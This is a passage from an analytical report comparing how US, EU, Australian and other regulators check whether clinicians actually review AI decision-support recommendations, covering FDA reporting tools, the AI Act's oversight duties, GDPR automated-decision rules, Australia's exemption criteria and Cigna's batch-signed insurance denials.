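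The first record of her case would probably be in the manufacturer's performance data, where the alert would count as a success because the software predicted sepsis and she developed it. If the nurse had read the alert and fetched a doctor, early antibiotics might have stopped the infection before it met the formal definition of sepsis, and the same alert could have been recorded as a false alarm. The size of this effect depends on how the manufacturer determines who had sepsis. At worst, if monitoring covers only predictions and outcomes, the software could appear to perform better in hospitals where staff ignore its alerts.

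Other files depend on someone taking action. The main ones under federal device law work as follows.

| Instrument | Who acts | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's adverse-event report | The hospital, within 10 working days | A death or serious injury in which the device may have been a factor |
| Manufacturer's adverse-event report | The manufacturer, usually within 30 days | The same, or a malfunction likely to cause such harm if it happened again |
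| Complaint file | The manufacturer | An allegation that the device is deficient, including in its usability |
| Inspection | The FDA, at the manufacturer's premises | The FDA's inspection programme, or a particular concern |
| Ordered surveillance study | The manufacturer | An FDA order, for instance where failure of the device would probably have serious consequences |
| Pre-authorised change plan | The manufacturer | A software change that the FDA agreed to in advance |

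**Adverse-event reports.** Under part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer when it has information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to it. The rules expressly include events that result from user error, so in principle they could cover a death that follows an unread alert. If the patient recovers after a slightly longer stay, nobody has to report anything.

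The hospital would first have to connect the death with an alert that somebody closed six hours before treatment began, and then decide that the device was a factor. Its investigators could reasonably conclude that it was not, because the software worked and the patient received the same care she would have had without it. They might blame staffing or triage instead. Even diligent investigators would have to infer that the nurse did not read the alert, either from her own account or from how quickly she closed it. A two-second dismissal is ambiguous, because a nurse who had just called the doctor about the same patient would also close the alert that quickly.

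Adverse-event reports are better at detecting the rare case that ends badly than the habit of leaving alerts unread. If one unread alert in eight concerns a patient with sepsis, as with the flagged stays in Michigan, and only some of those patients are seriously harmed by the delay, most unread alerts will cause no injury to report. A rise in reports might prompt the FDA to ask questions, but an absence of reports wouldn't show that nurses were careful, because vigilant colleagues could be preventing harm when careless nurses miss an alert.

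The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2026, requires device manufacturers to follow the international quality standard ISO 13485. The standard's definition of a complaint covers usability as well as safety and performance. If a head of nursing wrote to the manufacturer that staff had stopped reading the sepsis alerts, the message would belong in the complaint file, and the manufacturer would have to evaluate it and decide whether to investigate. An FDA inspector could later read the complaint and ask what the manufacturer had done about it.

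Inspectors can also now see a firm's internal audits and management reviews, which the old regulation kept out of routine inspections. If the firm's managers had discussed a chart showing that hospitals ignored four in five alerts, the FDA could find the minutes. But inspectors depend on what the firm has collected. The nurse's dismissal of an alert is in the hospital's record, and the manufacturer may truthfully say it has no record of it unless the hospital shares its data or someone complains.

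Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order the manufacturer of certain Class II and Class III devices to conduct post-market surveillance. The order specifies the question the study must answer. This is the only instrument in the table that could address clinician review directly. The FDA could ask, for example, how often clinicians dismissed alerts for patients who turned out to have sepsis, and how much later those patients received antibiotics. A study could answer that from aggregated hospital records, without identifying individual clinicians. The manufacturer would still have to persuade hospitals to take part, because the order doesn't bind them. The study would also detect delayed responses more easily than unread alerts, for the reason given earlier about quick dismissals.

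**Change plans.** Since December 2022, Congress has allowed manufacturers to describe planned software changes in a marketing application, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan would show the FDA that a manufacturer had retrained its model or moved a threshold, but not how nurses responded to the alerts. A change that doubled the number of alerts might pass every accuracy test in the plan and still lead more nurses to stop reading them.

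The hospital's log, which a later section examines, is the fullest evidence of the nurse's action apart from her own memory. The FDA's instruments could reveal that evidence after a death, a complaint or a special order, but none of them collects it routinely.

### What the FDA has proposed for software in use

The FDA has sought advice on these gaps. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers describe the user interface in their applications to the agency and, for some products, submit a plan for monitoring performance after launch. The monitoring recommendation mainly addresses drift, where new kinds of patients or changes in the data make the software less accurate.

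On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The topics included human-AI interaction, performance metrics, data sources and triggers for reassessment. A useful response might have proposed a way to measure whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

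Much of the reaction concerned who should monitor AI devices after launch. Hospitals and medical groups agreed that monitoring is needed but considered it the manufacturers' responsibility, MedTech Dive reported. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association replied that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and may not need post-market monitoring.

That argument is reasonable if the only question is whether the algorithm still works as it did at launch, although even a locked model can lose accuracy when the patients change. It is much weaker for clinician review. The software in the nurse's example could be identical to the version that passed its human-factors test, but the nurse had since learned from hundreds of false alarms that reading them was a waste of time.

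### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI is the technology behind chatbots and software that drafts medical reports. Sepsis ImmunoScore, with its fixed inputs and four categories, is a different sort of product, but the paper is relevant here because it discusses how the need for evidence should vary with the clinician's role. The agency's web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The page also leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal authority.

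The paper places each software function on a grid. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that takes firms through FDA review, describes the two axes in detail. One measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. The other has four levels of activity:

1. The software gives information without directing the user towards an action, as with a cardiovascular risk score.
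2. It directs the user towards an action, such as going to the emergency department.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts autonomously.

A generative sepsis tool could be at any of these levels. It might display a risk score, tell the nurse to fetch a doctor, prepare an antibiotic order that a doctor must approve, or place the order itself. A mistake would have serious consequences in each case, so the tool's position on the grid would depend mostly on the activity axis. The amount of testing would depend on that position, although Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny any region of the grid would bring.

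The third and fourth levels differ in whether a clinician supervises. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the lower-risk third level as action under *continuous* clinician supervision, which is a demanding standard if taken literally. But a manufacturer would have to place its product on the grid before launch, when it can show only that the software waits for approval. If doctors then approve every antibiotic order within a second, the product is still classified at the third level but operates close to the fourth.

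According to Innolitics, the FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance rather than its wording, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. The same reasoning could apply to supervision, so that an approval button would not make a product supervised without grounds to believe that the person pressing it exercises judgement.

Some proposed prelaunch tests partly address whether clinicians review the software's recommendations. Innolitics lists ten elements on which the FDA might have makers benchmark a device. One, on communication, includes automation bias. Another, for software that performs several steps on its own, includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions. These benchmarks would test how the product behaves. A checkpoint gives the clinician a chance to review, but its record would show only that someone clicked, not whether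 they reviewed the recommendation.

For products in use, the paper discusses three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. It also discusses whether software could do part of the supervision. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for such monitoring. Innolitics strongly supports that trade, arguing that premarket studies measure one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics has an obvious commercial interest, but its point about measuring at one moment is fair, and it applies to human-factors tests as much as to accuracy tests.

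All three kinds of monitoring, as described, examine the software's output. Once independent clinicians in the sample review have identified the wrong outputs, looking up what the treating clinicians did with them would take little extra work. That would give an estimate of how often clinicians fail to catch wrong advice, without tracking anyone's screen or gaze. Without that step, the FDA could accept weaker evidence before sale partly because a clinician is supervising the software, but not monitor that supervision after sale.

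The paper also does not change the boundary between device and non-device software. Covington points out that it does not help developers decide whether a generative function is a device, and Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* observes that the paper mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. The paper therefore does not answer the previous section's question of how a language model could satisfy Criterion 4.

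### Would the FDA need new powers?

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but the post-market ideas may need new authority. One difficulty she identifies is that, under the quality regulation, a design change triggers further verification after release, but generative software can drift without any discrete change. She adds that the FDA has previously suggested trading off premarket and post-market evidence but has been reluctant to adopt the idea.

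The sepsis order suggests that the FDA could check some of how clinicians respond to alerts without new authority from Congress. The order already requires a post-market performance plan for a Class II device, and the statute lists post-market surveillance among the special controls that the FDA may impose. A plan that must track the accuracy of the alerts could presumably also track how often clinicians dismiss correct ones. The bigger obstacle is that the FDA has no authority over the hospital that owns the data or the nurse who closes the alert.

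Congress may change some of this. In autumn 2026, Senator Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would settle which AI health products the FDA oversees and let the agency evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis. Those provisions are meant to get better versions to patients sooner, and would not help anyone find out whether clinicians check the software's recommendations. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's digital health director, Rick Abramson, has told the news outlet STAT that the discussion paper is meant to lead to formal guidance.

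### Who should answer for the human reviewer?

The comment period on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 submissions. Groups representing care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools, as reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

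The manufacturer should surely be responsible for how the software itself performs. A single hospital sees far fewer sepsis cases than a manufacturer that serves hundreds of hospitals, and it cannot inspect the model. The case for making the manufacturer responsible for the whole of the product's use is weaker, because the hospital decides how many patients each nurse looks after and often which staff receive the alerts, and it keeps the only record of how staff responded. If the manufacturer is responsible only for the algorithm and the hospital has no responsibility, nobody is responsible for alerts that go unread.

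The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a product's place on the consequences axis should depend partly on whether anyone reviews the output before it affects care, what qualifications that person has and how urgent the decision is. There is a good case for counting review in the manufacturer's favour. A wrong antibiotic order that a specialist will examine tomorrow is less dangerous than the same order sent straight to the pharmacy, and a framework that treated them alike would overstate the risk of the first. Including urgency also helps, because a sepsis alarm would then get little credit for review.

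But presence and qualifications are the parts of human review that a manufacturer can establish from a job description. The reduction in risk depends on how often the reviewer rejects a wrong output. In the notation of the first section, where *a* is the share of recommendations that are right and *w* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer accepts,

share of recommendations that are wrong and accepted = (1 − *a*)*w*.

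Suppose the software errs in 5% of cases. A reviewer who accepts 20% of its wrong recommendations reduces the errors that get through to 1% of cases. A reviewer who accepts 61% of them, as the participants did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, reduces them only to about 3%. Both reviewers could have the same qualifications and sit at the same point in the pathway.

The Chamber itself warns that sharp lines between categories would tempt manufacturers to design around them. A manufacturer could easily do this with supervision, by adding an "approve" button to an autonomous function so that it counts as supervised. The FDA could remove much of the temptation by giving credit for human review only where the manufacturer had measured *w*, first on test cases before launch and then on a sample of real cases. Providers would also have reason to support this requirement, because developers would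 have to show that doctors under ordinary working conditions can catch the errors they might later be blamed for.

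## The European Union and Australia: review does not remove the software from supervision

Software that checks a new prescription against the patient's other drugs and allergies is one of the FDA's standard examples of non-device software. The EU Court of Justice decided in December 2017 that comparable software is a medical device in the European Union. The case, Snitem (C-329/16), was the court's first ruling on when stand-alone software counts as a device, as Minssen, Mimler and Mak explain in *When does stand-alone software qualify as a medical device*.

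Philips sold a program for anaesthesia and resuscitation that used a patient's own data to help the doctor detect side effects, drug interactions and excessive doses, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General says medical prescription assistance software are medical devices*. France required prescription software to pass national certification. Philips and a trade association, Snitem, challenged the requirement in the French Conseil d'État, which referred the case to the EU court. They argued that the software already had a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Unlike the American developers described earlier, Philips wanted its product to count as a device, because device status would exempt it from French certification.

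The Court agreed that software is a medical device with respect to any function that uses patient-specific data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, according to Lexgo's *A drug prescription assistance software can be a medical device* (2018). The decision turned on the purpose the manufacturer gave the function, even though the software never acts on the body directly. The law covered the software even though the doctor would see each warning and still choose the drug. In the US statute, by contrast, the doctor's ability to check the software's recommendations is a condition of the exemption.

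### Rule 11 and surveillance after sale

The Court was interpreting a 1993 directive. Its replacement, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has applied since 2021 and is stricter about software. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For all three classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

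The antibiotic software from the first section, which the FDA may leave alone when only one option is appropriate, would therefore need a notified body in Europe. Read literally, Rule 11 might even put it in Class III, since the wrong antibiotic can kill a patient. The official classification guidance, MDCG 2019-11 (Sobande (2025) describes the June 2025 revision), is less strict because it bases the class on both the seriousness of the patient's condition and how much the software contributes to the decision. Software that only informs a doctor can therefore be in a lower class than software that diagnoses or treats, but the lowest class in the guidance's table is IIa.

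Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must actively collect data on its quality, performance and safety for as long as it remains in use. The manufacturer must use the data to update the risk assessment and the instructions, and to find ways to improve usability. It must report its findings at least every two years for a Class IIa device and every year for a Class IIb or III device. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

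Some of these rules address clinician review more directly than the FDA's order for sepsis software did. The MDR's definition of an incident includes use errors caused by ergonomic features. If the antibiotic software's list of inputs took three clicks to reach, and a doctor therefore missed that the software had never read the allergy note, the error could qualify as an incident. The manufacturer's plan for clinical follow-up must also aim to identify possible systematic misuse. If the instructions told doctors to check the allergy record before accepting a drug, and hardly any did, it would be hard not to call that systematic misuse.

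However, the manufacturer would first have to find out, and the MDR does not require hospitals to send it routine data on how doctors respond. Nor does it require the manufacturer to measure how often doctors accept wrong recommendations. Surveillance may also become less frequent. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would lower the class of some software, let manufacturers of Class IIb and III devices report every two years after the first year, and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents to 30 days.

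### One hospital under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. A medical device is high-risk under the Act if it is or contains an AI system and a notified body must assess it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* calls these conditions the two gateway tests. Rule 11 requires a notified body to assess nearly all decision support, so whether such software is high-risk usually depends on whether it is or contains an AI system. A drug-interaction checker that only looks up pairs of drugs in a list written by pharmacists is probably not an AI system, so only the MDR would apply to it.

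MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* (MDCG 2025-6) is the official guidance on how device law and the AI Act interact. It is not legally binding and mainly addresses manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities. It treats the "manufacturer" in device law as the "provider" in the AI Act, but it distinguishes the AI Act's "deployer" from device law's "user", as GMP Publishing's *Dual application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based medical devices* notes. The user is the doctor or other person who handles the device, while the deployer is whoever has authority over its use, usually the hospital. The AI Act therefore regulates the hospital directly, which the FDA cannot do.

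Suppose a hospital in Utrecht buys a version of the antibiotic software that uses machine learning.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The doctors the hospital assigns to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name, particularly where a system provides recommendations for human decisions.

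This secures the opportunity for review. The provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a slide in the training course, but a doctor who is aware of automation bias can still sign whatever the software suggests. The word "effectively" gives a notified body some room to ask for evidence of the quality of review. For example, it could ask the provider to show doctors twenty cases with a wrong antibiotic and report how many they rejected, but Article 14 doesn't prescribe such a test. Much will depend on the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance, which were not expected to be complete before late 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). If the standards require only warnings and an override button, most providers will presumably supply nothing more.

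The Act is much stricter about one use outside medicine. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people. The EU's legislators therefore required both a review and a record of it where they thought the risk justified them. Requiring two doctors to confirm every antibiotic would be unworkable on a ward, but recording which doctor confirmed one would be fairly easy.

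Article 12 sets a more general requirement for the hospital's software. The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that others can identify risks, monitor the product after sale and follow its operation. A sensible log for the antibiotic software would include the time, the software version, the inputs and the recommendation. Article 12 does not explicitly require it to record the doctor's response or whether she opened the explanation.

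The log therefore records what the software did. It could still help an auditor check clinicians' review indirectly, because the auditor needs a complete list of recommendations before asking what doctors did with them. Without that list, a hospital might find only the cases that somebody remembered or complained about.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject a recommendation arguably lacks the authority. It is less clear whether "support" includes enough time, and the Act sets no minimum. Giving a doctor forty orders to sign in ten minutes makes effective oversight close to impossible, and a regulator could reasonably say so.

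It is also unclear whether the overseer has to be the doctor who signs. The hospital might appoint a pharmacist to monitor the software's overall performance and investigate odd patterns. That could be good oversight even if nobody independently reviews each recommendation. Article 14 does suggest oversight of individual outputs, because it requires that overseers be able to reject an output "in any particular situation", but it doesn't thereby require them to review every output.

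Article 26 provides the strongest, though less conspicuous, basis for requiring the review itself. The hospital must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions, and it must monitor the system's operation on the basis of those instructions. If the instructions say that a doctor must compare each recommendation with the allergy record, the hospital must take measures to ensure that doctors do so. It would struggle to defend those measures if it had never checked whether they worked.

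So the provider's choice of words partly determines how far the hospital's duty extends. This gives a provider that worries about lawsuits an incentive to write that the clinician must verify every output, because only the hospital has to find the time to do it. A notified body should probably ask whether test users could follow such an instruction at the pace of hospital work.

The hospital must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. If it finds that using the software as instructed may pose a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These duties help preserve evidence, but six months is short for medicine because a patient who develops a resistant infection may not suspect the first antibiotic until the log is gone. The ordinary medical record will last much longer. The Act also requires employers to inform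 staff before introducing such a system at work.

Fines for deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides to what extent public bodies, which include many European hospitals, can be fined. Article 26 still goes much further than US device law because it makes someone other than the manufacturer responsible for how oversight works in practice. It does not require evidence that a doctor reviewed a given recommendation.

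### When the hospital's duties begin

None of these duties binds the Utrecht hospital yet. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Negotiators agreed on the amending law on 7 May 2026. It was approved in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review.

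The AI Act's high-risk requirements are now due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, the date for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. They apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). Annex III mostly covers areas such as employment and policing, but it also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so the later date may not cover all of a hospital's software.

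A device already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only after a significant change in its design, as OpenRegulatory explains (using the old start date of August 2027). If the Utrecht hospital buys its software in 2027 and the provider never changes the design significantly, Articles 12, 14 and 26 might never apply to that software. However, the original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals.

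The EU nearly took medical devices out of this regime. A coalition of member states led by Germany wanted to move them, along with other products, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly and the EU has to write any AI requirements into the law for each type of product. Mondaq reports that the agreement in May moved only machinery. For medical devices, negotiators chose a narrower mechanism that lets the Commission use implementing acts to limit AI Act requirements where device law already has similar ones. Device law has no close equivalent of Article 26, so the hospital's duties are likely to be among the hardest to remove this way.

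The Omnibus therefore did not adopt the proposal to take medical devices out, but the proposal has survived in the separate reform of the device regulations. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met, Germany's TÜV association warned against this change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members include organisations that test devices commercially, so they have a stake in the outcome. On clinician review, though, the warning has merit, because a move to Section B would remove the hospital's duties under Article 26 unless legislators recreated them elsewhere. The device regulations would be an odd place for those duties because they are about manufacturers.

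Critics reply that the combined rules deprive patients of useful products. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* (2026), from the Dutch trade press, reports that OpenEvidence, an American decision-support tool reportedly used by 42% of US doctors, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026 because the company says it cannot realistically meet the obligations on high-risk systems. If the tool improves care, its absence is a real loss for patients. But the AI Act's high-risk obligations had not begun in April 2026, so they can't by themselves have forced the company out that month. Fear of future costs, or of the MDR, which was already in force, would explain the decision better.

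### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law already offers another route. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law, but these exceptions are narrower when the decision relies on health data. A wrong antibiotic or a refused operation surely affects a patient significantly. Hospitals have usually been able to argue that Article 22 does not apply because a doctor makes the decision.

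That answer became less certain on 7 December 2023, when the Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend.

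The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had rights only against the bank, which could not explain the score, and not against the agency, which could.

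The reasoning in SCHUFA could apply to software that scores patients for admission to intensive care. If a doctor signs every decision but patients below a certain score almost never get a bed, the score might be the decision and the signature a formality. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in their 2018 guidelines. These say that human involvement must be more than token, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They also advise organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess the impact of their data processing.

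This concerns the act of review more directly than Article 14 of the AI Act does, because the question is what people did with the output. The GDPR also makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies, so a hospital that relied on its doctors' involvement could not simply point to a policy and leave the patient to disprove that involvement.

There are good reasons to doubt that the ruling applies as directly to hospitals. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a hospital commonly runs the software itself or has the vendor process data on its behalf. The hospital then controls both the score and the treatment, and the gap that troubled the Court largely disappears. The holding also concerns contracts, and allocating an intensive care bed is not much like granting a loan. Finally, the doctor has usually examined the patient and so has information that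 the software lacks.

Good medicine also often means drawing strongly on a score. Guidelines recommend that doctors consider blood thinners for patients with an irregular heartbeat once a stroke-risk score reaches a given level. If software calculates the score and doctors nearly always follow the guideline, a literal reading of SCHUFA would class ordinary evidence-based treatment as automated decision-making. Courts will probably want to avoid that, and could do so by asking whether the doctor considered anything beyond the score. They would then need evidence of what the doctor considered, which a high rate of agreement cannot provide, for the reasons given in the first section.

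The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on any of this for clinical software. It is unclear how strongly a doctor must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision, or whether a court would assess that reliance in one patient's case or across the hospital's cases.

If a patient did succeed, she might learn more about the software than her doctor knows. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. That standard would be difficult to meet with the language models discussed earlier, because their written rationale may not match what produced the recommendation.

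### Australia: exempt software stays a device

Australia's rules fall between those of the US and the EU. Decision-support software covered by an exemption does not have to appear in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, the list of products that companies may lawfully supply, but it is still a medical device. The Australian Government (2020) created the exemption to reduce the regulatory burden on lower-risk products, and it took effect in February 2021.

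The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's device regulator, has since reviewed the exemption, and amended criteria apply from 1 November 2026. According to the TGA's *NOTIFICATION FORM*, software now has to meet five:

1. The manufacturer intends it only to assist a health professional's decision by making a recommendation.
2. It does not process or analyse medical images or signals from other medical devices, including diagnostic tests.
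3. The manufacturer does not intend it to replace the professional's clinical judgement.
4. The manufacturer does not intend it to make a diagnosis or treatment decision itself.
5. It displays the guidelines, calculations or logic behind its recommendations, so that the professional can readily interpret and verify them while using the software.

The condition about clinical judgement was already in the 2021 version, and the TGA interpreted it broadly. The TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation*, which the agency is still revising to match the amendments, says that software fails the condition if it provides information that the professional cannot independently verify. It counts verifying the accuracy and source of information among the steps of clinical judgement. Software that checks the information for a doctor could therefore fail because it replaces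 the doctor's judgement, even if the doctor still makes the final choice.

The fifth criterion is new and is stricter than Criterion 4 as the FDA interprets it. An American manufacturer can put much of the basis for a recommendation in a manual, but an Australian one must display the logic in the software, in a form that doctors can use in their work setting. Software meant for a ten-minute consultation probably does not qualify if its explanation takes twenty minutes to read.

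Both rules nevertheless concern the opportunity for review, as two examples in the TGA's guidance show most clearly. In one, a doctor in an emergency department uses an asthma module based on a published handbook. In the other, a doctor in intensive care receives a sepsis alert from a proprietary tool. Both doctors review the recommendations, select one and sign electronically. Only the asthma module is exempt, so the signature makes no difference to the classification. The sepsis tool monitors patients, raises an alert when a threshold is crossed, and does not show the logic behind its alerts.

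| Software | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of drug interactions | Non-device | Device | Exempt device, if it meets all the criteria |
| Warns of sepsis by monitoring patients | Device | Device | Device that must be on the register |
| Names one antibiotic for a patient | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the requirements | Device | Probably a device that must be on the register |

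Exempt software must still comply with the Essential Principles, Australia's safety and performance requirements for all devices. The sponsor, the company that imports or supplies the software, must report adverse events, follow the advertising rules, and notify the TGA within 20 days of supplying an exempt product. The TGA can order a recall or ask the manufacturer whether the software complies. However, no conformity assessment procedure currently applies, so nobody outside the company has to inspect the software before a hospital uses it.

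Notification is a modest duty, but it gives the TGA a list of exempt products and a company to contact about each one. The FDA has no such list of non-device software. If Australian hospitals reported that doctors had stopped reading a product's explanations, the TGA could at least find the sponsor. However, it doesn't routinely collect evidence of whether doctors read them, or request any on the notification form.

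### What the Australian review found

The TGA consulted on the exemption from March to May 2024. It listed concerns it had heard, including that doctors may find it hard to verify a product's performance at the time of use and that many companies falsely claim to be exempt. TGA's *Proposed clarification of how Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) software is regulated* (2024) reports that the consultation drew 35 responses and that 63% of respondents supported the amended criteria. The percentage means little with so few responses, but the objections are informative. Opponents said that the necessary detail would not fit on the screen, would make the software harder to use, would be too technical to help clinicians, and could expose trade secrets.

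The trade-secret objection is the weakest. A company that wants to keep its logic secret can still apply to have the product included in the register, where the regulator has more control. It loses only an exemption that depends on openness. The objection about technical detail is stronger. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables, and a complete display of its calculations would show the "logic" without helping a doctor understand it. The requirement that the doctor can "readily interpret" the display should exclude such a display, but some accurate models may then have none that qualifies.

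According to the TGA, an earlier version of its guidance said that AI-enabled decision support would not meet the exemption criteria. The current version drops that statement but still excludes opaque software, whether or not it uses machine learning. This is an improvement, because the old rule would have excluded a short decision tree that a computer had learned from data and any doctor could follow by hand. It will probably still be hard for large language models to qualify.

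A more recent review by the TGA shows that a regulator may know little about software whose makers classify it themselves. The review covered digital scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and then looked closely at the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices. Some suppliers may never have considered whether their products were medical devices. The TGA also found that users may struggle to understand the basis for a scribe's diagnosis or treatment recommendations.

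The TGA's guidance on scribes requires a supplier in that position to stop selling the product until it is on the register, remove the function, or establish that it meets the criteria for exempt decision support. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* reports that the agency is moving to compliance action, and that one of its officials complained of too little transparency and feedback from products in use. *TGA publishes consultation findings* (Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency's wider review of AI, published in July 2025, found the existing device rules broadly suitable, with some targeted reforms. The scribe review suggests that finding the products may be a bigger problem than the wording of the rules.

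### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's approach resembles the American one. Health Canada's 2019 guidance excludes software from the device rules if it only supports a health professional's decisions, does not process images or signals, and is not intended to replace clinical judgement. The agency's February 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices covers evidence before sale and plans for monitoring afterwards, but only for products that remain devices. Canadian hospitals have had to report serious device incidents themselves since 2019. Health Canada would not learn from the guidance or the reporting duty whether doctors review the recommendations of excluded software.

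In Great Britain, guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says that software which calculates or interprets data may be a medical device if the professional does not review the raw data. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale. A national commission that the MHRA launched that September is advising on new rules for AI in healthcare. In data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in early 2026. They do not specify how much review a doctor must do for it to count as meaningful, but ministers can do so by regulation.

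## Insurance denials signed in seconds, and state laws that require a clinician's own review

American health insurers employ doctors, known as medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Many states require one of them to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The software that sorts these claims is not a medical device, because it helps decide who pays, not how to treat patients. But as with hospital software, the question is whether the professional who signed had checked the recommendation. Internal records from one insurer, Cigna, provide part of the answer.

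### How PxDx worked

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses it accepted for each. When a bill arrived, software checked its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. Cigna paid matching claims automatically and sent the rest to a medical director for denial. Former employees said that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

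Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The first doctor probably never looked at his records, but the second apparently did and still gave a poor reason, so requiring doctors to review his records would not have been enough to get him a good decision.

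The system saved money only if each review cost very little. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so conventional reviews would have cost more than they saved.

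### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

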